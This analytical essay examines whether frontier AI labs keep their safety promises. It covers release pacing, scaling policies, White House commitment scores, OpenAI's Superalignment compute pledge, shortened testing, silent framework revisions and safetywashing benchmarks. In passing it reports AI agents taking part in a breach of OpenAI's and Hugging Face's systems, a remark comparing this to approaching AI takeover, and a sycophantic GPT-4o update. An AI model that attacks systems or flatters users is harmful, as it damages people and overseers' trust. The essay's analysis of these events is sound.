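OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at fairly steady intervals of about 13 to 15 months. But it also released other strong models in between, including o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If all of these count, the intervals are a few months or less. The labs never said which releases should count as steps, so either side can choose the series that suits it.

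The dates are also a poor guide to the size of each step, which can surprise the lab itself. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". Afterwards it concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

The interval between releases is long enough only if people can learn what they need to know before the next one. In its post explaining the new version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. This is good evidence against the small-steps claim because Anthropic has no reason to exaggerate the problem, except perhaps to excuse loosening its own policy.

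OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, 37 and 91 pages long, on 26 August 2026. OpenAI began rolling out Astra eight days later, which left outsiders very little time to examine the reports. According to Axios, an internal model from the same family as Astra had taken part in the breach of OpenAI's own systems.

Governments have adapted slowly. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. The law requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but WYSO reported that the threshold is high. Much of the official response followed an accident, including the investigations into OpenAI that more than 15 states opened after the attack. Defenders of early release can argue that there would have been even less regulation if the public had never used these systems, but this can't be tested.

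The claim about sudden jumps is the hardest to check because it concerns what would happen after a long pause, and no frontier lab has taken one. Outsiders can check only whether progress has been smooth without a pause. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, compared the Hugging Face attack with incidents six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was an impression rather than a measurement, but if she is right, dangerous behaviour advanced sharply during half a year of continuous building and releasing. The agents also became more dangerous partly by pooling their work, which is a different mechanism from the spare computing power in the overhang argument.

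### Whether rivals followed the careful lab

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 scaling policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied its safety measures. This partly happened. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, four more joined them, and twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's comparison. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

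Anthropic can't claim all the credit for rivals adopting scaling policies. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea. Rivals may have adopted these policies because METR persuaded them or because governments asked for them in Seoul.

The companies also copied the form of Anthropic's policy more fully than its content. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's finding that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks and gave Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Typical frameworks fell far short of the best practices already used elsewhere, so the low scores may reflect what companies chose to adopt rather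 than what was feasible. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the most expensive part of its policy, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to careless rivals. If the prediction were right, the promise to pause should have spread too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that differences between frameworks could cause a race to the bottom, because one company's precautions achieve less when others don't match them.

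A careful lab may also raise its rivals' standards without slowing anyone down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In this model, voluntary audits can reduce the risk by increasing safety work, but they don't change how much each lab gains from going faster. A voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

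The evidence so far suggests that rivals will follow a careful lab when doing so requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's policy also had some effect inside the company. Karnofsky believes it made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

### What a failed prediction says about sincerity

A failed prediction does not by itself show that the forecaster was insincere, because sincere people are often wrong. Someone who honestly gives each of several events an 80% chance should expect about one in five not to happen. An insincere forecaster might make fewer mistakes by keeping predictions vague. If a lab's errors all favoured earlier release, outsiders would have some reason to suspect motivated belief, but not dishonesty.

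The response to a failure is more revealing. Someone with a reasoned belief should admit the error, explain which assumption was wrong, and change something, even if the change is expensive. The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. That promise conflicts with its commercial interest, since users in the tests had liked the model. The promise is fairly good evidence that OpenAI sincerely wants to learn, and it would be better evidence if OpenAI held back a popular model because of it.

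In its 2026 post, Anthropic took the unusual step of grading its own predictions. It wrote that its policy had encouraged better safeguards and similar frameworks elsewhere, but that its capability thresholds hadn't produced the agreement about risk it had hoped for. A company interested only in its reputation would probably have left out the failures. But the lesson Anthropic drew from them also freed it from its most burdensome promise, so the admission was less of a sacrifice than it looks.

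One supporter of scaling policies reacted differently in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The commenter had always held that these policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, and now thought people should place less weight on that strategy. Someone with a reasoned belief would respond this way, saying in advance what the argument depends on and becoming less confident when that condition looks weaker.

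### What a usable forecast would contain

A forecast is easy to check if it contains a date, a threshold, a probability and a scoring rule. Suppose a lab announced a 90% chance that nobody would find a severe flaw in its new model, other than those listed in its safety report, within six months of release. It would have to define "severe" beforehand and let somebody else decide whether a flaw qualified.

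The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the lab gave a 90% chance that no severe flaw would appear, it would score (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if none appeared and 0.81 if one did. A critic who gave the same prediction a 60% chance would score 0.16 if none appeared and 0.36 if one did.

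One release wouldn't show much about who judges risk better, but ten might. If severe flaws appeared after two of the ten, the lab's average score would be 0.17 and the critic's 0.20, so the lab would have judged the risk better. If they appeared after three, the critic would have judged it better, with 0.22 to the lab's 0.25. Because all ten releases would be scored, neither side could choose afterwards which ones to count.

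Few of the labs' public claims come close to being predictions that can be checked against events. In OpenAI's 2023 essay on AGI, Altman wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, but he didn't say how to measure either. He promised to change plans if the balance of risks shifted, but he didn't name a threshold. He also wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. That is a good reason to avoid confident forecasts, but an uncertain forecaster can still give a probability, such as 50%.

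Karnofsky came closer when he reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a "reasonable probability" that their models would, within two years, reach capabilities likely to cross the policy's next thresholds. His statement has a date and specific thresholds, but "reasonable" could mean 20% or 60%, and Anthropic had just explained how hard it was to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company has also promised to grade its progress towards the goals in its safety roadmap, but those goals are for its own work, and it could meet them even if it was wrong about the risk.

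Developers who simulate deployment before a release come closest to a proper forecast, since they estimate how often a model will misbehave and then measure how often it does. Their estimates cover only particular kinds of bad replies. A lab could do the same for its larger claims by publishing, before each release, how likely it thinks a severe surprise is and how long it expects to need to understand the model.

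## Written safety commitments compared with conduct

A company's written commitment is a forecast of its own behaviour. Outsiders can check it more easily than a forecast about the world, because it is on paper and the company largely controls the outcome. Several research teams have scored many companies on many promises at once, which reduces the problem of hand-picked examples.

### Promises to the White House

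The Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether each company had described secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees had access.

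Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Because companies passed about half of the questions, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, largely because the promises were vague. For instance, signatories had promised to protect children without saying what that required.

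OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Apple 13%. The other six, including Cohere, Palantir and Stability AI, scored between 37% and 47%. The average across all 16 companies was 53%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score zero on security. A pass doesn't show that signing changed a company's conduct, because the company may have been doing the same thing before. The researchers also gave credit for good conduct even when a company did something that undermined it. Meta earned its point on child safety by working with child-protection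 organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

### Whether companies keep the cheap promises

If labs made safety promises mainly for their reputation, we would expect them to have kept the easy ones more often than the demanding ones. Some of the White House scores fit this pattern. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one that evidently shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 described what their models could do, which also promotes the models, while five published safety evaluations.

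Other scores don't fit the idea that companies keep the promises that are cheap and look good. Paying outsiders to report flaws in AI systems costs little and looks good, yet eight companies scored zero for it. No company passed the question about helping citizens understand AI, which should be one of the cheapest promises to keep. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, which takes substantial engineering. Half of them passed most of that test automatically because they made no such models, but the other half averaged 84%.

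Protecting model weights had the lowest average, which Wang and colleagues put at 23%, or 17% if Palantir gets no marks for this commitment instead of full marks. The low score probably reflects secrecy as well as the expense of strong security, since a lab has commercial reasons to protect its weights and good reasons not to explain publicly how it does so.

The data are therefore weak evidence that companies keep less burdensome promises more often. Nobody estimated the burden of each promise before seeing the scores, and sorting them afterwards can make the pattern look stronger than it is. A fair test would be to have people who haven't seen the results rank the 30 items by burden, then compare their ranking with the scores.

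### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI also announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It was much more specific about resources in this separate promise, saying it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

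OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on how one reads the pledge. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so it owed the team 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would have been 5% in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth. A defender can therefore say that a team with far less than 20% of OpenAI's chips after ten months may have been getting what it was promised. The rejected requests are harder to defend, and dissolving the team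 ended any chance that it would get more later.

Five senators asked OpenAI in the summer of 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that it had always meant the 20% of computing power for safety work across the whole company, and Altman repeated this in a public post. The original announcement gives this some support, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it offered the computing power for controlling superintelligence. Safety work across the company could also include work that any chatbot business needs, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. Under this wider definition, OpenAI might meet much of the target by counting work it was already doing. Altman's post gave no figures to show whether it had.

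OpenAI had the chips, so inability doesn't explain the shortfall. Changed circumstances are a better explanation, since demand for ChatGPT was growing and chips were scarce. But a company reserves computing power for safety research because it expects to have more profitable uses for it. If Fortune's sources were right, the shortfall is strong evidence that the pledge didn't govern how OpenAI allocated its chips, but weaker evidence that the people who announced it were insincere. Sutskever had chosen to lead the team, so he may well have meant the pledge while others decided who got the chips.

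OpenAI still scored highest on the White House commitments, because its 20% pledge wasn't one of the eight. One of the five questions it failed was whether it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

### Less time for testing

Delaying a model's release for testing also costs money. If a company with revenue of $10 billion a year expects a new model to add 5%, each month of delay costs about $42 million in revenue, not counting any customers who leave for a rival.

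In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. In 2024 the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI fit its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI responded then that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

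OpenAI replied in 2025 that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In response to a complaint that it sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

OpenAI had never promised a particular length of testing, so shorter tests didn't break a written commitment. But it had promised to test specially trained versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, for example in making a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. OpenAI responded that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it was confident in its methods.

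Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the cut, because software can run a fixed set of questions overnight. It is less convincing for open-ended testing, in which people look for abilities that nobody thought to test for. But more time doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two weeks after the Financial Times report, and its expert testers had enough time to become uneasy about the update, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A lab that sincerely thinks its tests have improved is therefore about as likely to shorten them as one that wants to think so. The shorter tests would be better evidence of motive if outsiders could see whether OpenAI had shortened only the tests it had automated.

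### Promises too vague to break

A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by wording it loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance each counted for a quarter of the overall score.

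Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%.

The frameworks were weakest on promises that would have let someone outside the company make a decision. Ten of the twelve had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model, but most of them left the final decision to executives. No company promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference. Such a promise would cost almost no money, but the company could no longer control what the public learned about its model.

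Some strong promises may also be cheap for the company that makes them. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits, well above most of the leading labs. The researchers point out that companies outside the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they publish. (They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework.)

Vague wording has innocent explanations. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on much stronger models, so a careful company may not want to commit to one. California can also now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives any company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

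The scores cover documents rather than behaviour, and the researchers give xAI as an example of the difference. The company committed to sharing its test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report. Its draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were poor measures of danger, which would be a good reason to drop them. But it dropped them just after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them and didn't explain why, so it gave outsiders no reason to prefer that explanation.

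### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct as well as documents. For the July edition, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and graded each company in six areas. The experts chose their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

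| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Wording of framework (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
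| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute also judged that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to practice because they did not match their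 companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

The grades are weak evidence of sincerity, partly because the institute has a position in the dispute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. An executive who sincerely believed that building AI quickly was safer would refuse to sign the statement and lose marks for acting on that belief. The more useful indicators for judging motive are those on which the company's own argument and the institute's demands agree, such as publishing serious incidents.

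### Revising a promise quietly

A company that finds a safety commitment inconvenient can rewrite it instead of breaking it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers what they have rewritten. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible for it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what the company would do about a bad result.

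Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Zhu classified a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account mentioned the subject but not the direction or substance, and silent otherwise.

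Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of the changes, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118 (30%), so 64% were not fully announced. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent or partially announced | Wholly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
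| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so this doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If each addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings, removals and moves made up slightly less than half of all changes.

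Some of the silent changes were important. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment in its first policy with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the changes. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training until 2026, when it openly dropped it. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling access for government and outside researchers. Its 2025 framework made this discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned it. Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

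When a company weakens a promise openly, as Anthropic did in 2026, it exposes itself to criticism and gives reasons that others can test. A company has more reason to drop a promise silently if it merely finds the promise inconvenient than if it has honestly concluded that the promise was a mistake and can explain why. Silence also defeats the purpose of making a binding commitment in public, because people can't penalise a company for a retreat they haven't noticed.

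But companies often fail to list changes they would have no reason to hide. Zhu offers an innocent explanation based on "structural secrecy", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. The people who write the list describe the themes they had in mind and overlook changes to individual commitments. Deletions are especially easy to miss because nothing in the new text marks them. Commitments also move to other documents, as when Anthropic transferred its security audits to a separate compliance framework without telling readers of the policy.

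Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If oversight were the only cause, the two rates should be the same. Assuming 52% is the rate of innocent omission, it would account for about 97 of the 130 weakenings that companies didn't clearly announce, leaving 33 that might reflect a wish to avoid attention. Even if all 33 do, carelessness would still explain about three-quarters of the unclear weakenings, so any one of them is weak evidence of motive. The gap is only three points for wholly silent changes, which made up 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

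Companies therefore seem to describe weakened commitments vaguely more often than they hide the changes completely. When Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it replaced an example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with a reference to "historical rates". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The company may have meant other definitions that it had made more precise, but a reader would have assumed that this threshold had become more precise too, when it had become less so.

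The percentages also give every change the same weight. Microsoft's decision to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as Anthropic's silent change to the pause commitment. Anthropic made that change in its first revision, even though this was the only revision in which the company announced weakenings more clearly than strengthenings.

Zhu is the only human who judged the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, although 165 of the 392 changes are in Anthropic's own documents. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change fully or partially. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the wholly silent share fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader share, which includes partly disclosed changes, fell only from 67% to 64%. The broader figure is therefore more reliable.

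A company can remove most of the doubt by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic has done this for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. It could have listed the commitments it had changed, even if it thought a redline of such a thorough rewrite would be unreadable. California law requires a developer to justify material changes but not to list each one, and under the European code of practice developers need only explain how and why a framework changed. Companies did not fully announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before the California law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five after it.

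## Safetywashing: research and benchmarks presented as safety

OpenAI told senators that it had always meant its commitment of a fifth of its computing power to cover safety work across the whole company, which raised the question of what counts as safety work. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm that nobody asked for, but also easier to sell. A lab can truthfully describe the same project as safety to regulators and as product development to investors. Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents work as a contribution to safety though it contributes little.

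### Where the word came from

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a LessWrong post, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them, though Scholl warned that this claim came from a book hostile to the company. His AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood it, the company argued that the work would involve collecting feedback about what people want.

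Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter.

Scholl thought the most typical cases of greenwashing involve deception, but he didn't limit the idea to them. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do the environment a little good, and some of the people who put up the signs sincerely care, though he suspected hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper. A safetywashed project can also do some good, and the person running it can be sincere. One commenter said they had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later concluded that they had been looking for something that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained idea of how it would help.

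*Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, listed ways a company could do it. It could choose whichever safety problem was most convenient, use "safety" to mean that its chatbot isn't hateful, or publicise a safety team that has little power. The post also pointed out that a company that gets credit for the label has less reason to do the work. A commenter replied that the analogy with greenwashing fails because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. This makes it hard to accuse a lab of safetywashing, because critics have to know that the work contributes little, and researchers often disagree about that.

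In a comment on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, recommended a questionnaire asking researchers to explain how their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Another commenter compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and expected it to make safetywashing worse by pushing researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written explanation at least can't change with the audience, and gives critics something definite to dispute.

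### Whether the charge implies bad intent

People who use the word "safetywashing" often disagree about what they are alleging. In August 2025 an Anthropic employee invited LessWrong readers to apply to the company's fellows programme, in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers on safety projects. A reader objected that two of the six papers from the latest round weren't really about safety. One showed that models given longer to reason sometimes do worse. The other described a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which, according to its abstract, could improve the training of the strongest models.

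The second paper reported gains on two tests, one for truthfulness and one for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reader thought neither test measured what it was supposed to. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model can improve on it by knowing more. The other test consisted almost entirely of innocuous requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, which give a model little opportunity to do harm. A defender of the paper could reply that people won't be able to check the answers of systems much more capable than themselves, so a method that needs no human answers might help to supervise those systems. The reader had anticipated this argument and noted that the method rewards answers that are consistent with one another, and a model with bad goals could be perfectly consistent. If helping AI to train better AI counts as safety research,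 almost any work on self-improving AI would count too.

The reader called this a central example of safetywashing, and later added that the researchers probably hadn't done it intentionally. One participant, who knew several of the people involved, considered the word an attack on their motives. The supervisors had worried about AI long before they joined a company, and they believed the work was useful. They might be mistaken, perhaps because they lived in a bubble, but that is a simpler explanation than being both mistaken and insincere, so an accuser needs extra evidence of insincerity. This participant also thought some true believers would have resigned and denounced the lab if it were deliberately safetywashing.

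An opponent answered that nobody had alleged a conscious plot. The opponent argued that, with billions of dollars at stake, outsiders should regard a leading AI company's safety research much as they would a tobacco company's research on cigarette safety. The tobacco company's statisticians, in the opponent's view, mostly found some way to think of their work as honest. The opponent added that silence is weak evidence, because many people who knew the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was taking reckless risks said little before it collapsed.

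The two could both be right, because the first was rejecting strategic justification and the second was alleging motivated belief. The argument from simplicity works well against a conspiracy but less well against bias, which is so common among people with a financial stake, as in drug research, that it hardly counts as an extra assumption.

But one doubtful paper can't show bias, because an honest mistake and a motivated one look the same. The opponent's own definition refers to reasoning errors that correlate with the company's interests, and establishing a correlation takes many cases. The fellows programme offered two cases. One doesn't fit the accusation very well, since a company that sells models on their ability to reason gains little from a paper showing that more reasoning can make them worse. Another participant pointed out that research often ends up somewhere other than where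 it started, and that this line of work had begun years earlier at FAR AI, a separate safety organisation.

### Testing what a safety benchmark measures

Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues later studied safetywashing without asking about anyone's motives. *Safetywashing* (2024) defines the term as misrepresenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. It measures how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which developers score models, follow their general ability.

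They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and collected the scores of 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models not yet tuned for conversation. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more. They arranged the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

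Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, PC₁. Each model's capabilities score is its row of results multiplied by the weights and added up:

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

With two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score zero. Across the 12 real benchmarks, the score captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Even if the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have captured roughly a fifth, because so few models were tested that some benchmarks would have correlated by chance. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10,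 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they scored the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's method compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 80%. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 30%.

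Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. Where developers hadn't published this amount, the researchers estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

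Ren and colleagues tested two popular measures of alignment with human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and a language model grades the answers. Among chat models, MT-Bench had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training computation. The figures for Chatbot Arena were 62.1% and 61.5%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. MT-Bench scores were therefore about as strongly correlated with general capability as scores on two ability tests are with each other.

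This isn't surprising, since people usually prefer answers from smarter assistants. But it means a lab can train a larger model, watch its MT-Bench score rise, and announce progress on alignment without publishing a false number. OpenAI launched Astra as both the most intelligent and the most aligned model in the world. The second claim would have added little to the first if it had rested on tests like MT-Bench.

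Other safety properties don't automatically improve as models get larger. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models much harder to trick or manipulate without necessarily making them more capable, which is the progress they want the field to measure. Some properties may even get worse, because a more capable model can help a malicious user do more damage. If a benchmark's scores are negatively correlated with capability, a lab can't improve its score by training a bigger model, so a better score is much stronger evidence of safety work. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report the correlation.

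### What the correlations leave open

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since ranking models by the number of letters in their names would probably produce one too. With 26 models, a random ranking gives a correlation between about −40% and 40% in 95% of cases, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A low correlation may mean that the benchmark measures a separate safety property, or that it measures nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn only that a benchmark with a high correlation is open to abuse.

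The high figures are also imprecise because there were so few models. If all 26 chat models had Chatbot Arena ratings, a rough 95% confidence interval around 62.1% would run from about 30% to 80%. That is probably too narrow, since several models came from the same families and weren't really independent observations.

A high correlation could also arise partly from deliberate safety work, because the companies that can afford the most computation can usually also afford the most safety training. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this for MT-Bench, where base models without such training still showed a correlation of 64.2%, and some of the best beat many chat models. Their case is therefore strong for this benchmark, but the same question arises for each of the others.

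A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that follows instructions reliably, for example, is less likely to cause an accident. The correlation suggests only that labs will produce this kind of safety anyway by making models more capable. Labs therefore don't deserve credit for it, but people who argue for deploying AI quickly could take it as good news, because one kind of safety improves along with the product.

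A lab that wants credit for a safety score could report how far the score exceeds what its model's capability predicts. Suppose a lab's new model scores 70 on a safety benchmark where equally capable models average 60. The lab has done something to earn the extra 10 points. If its previous model scored 50 when equally capable models averaged 40, the score has risen by 20 but the margin is still 10, so the lab can't truthfully say that its safety work has improved since then.

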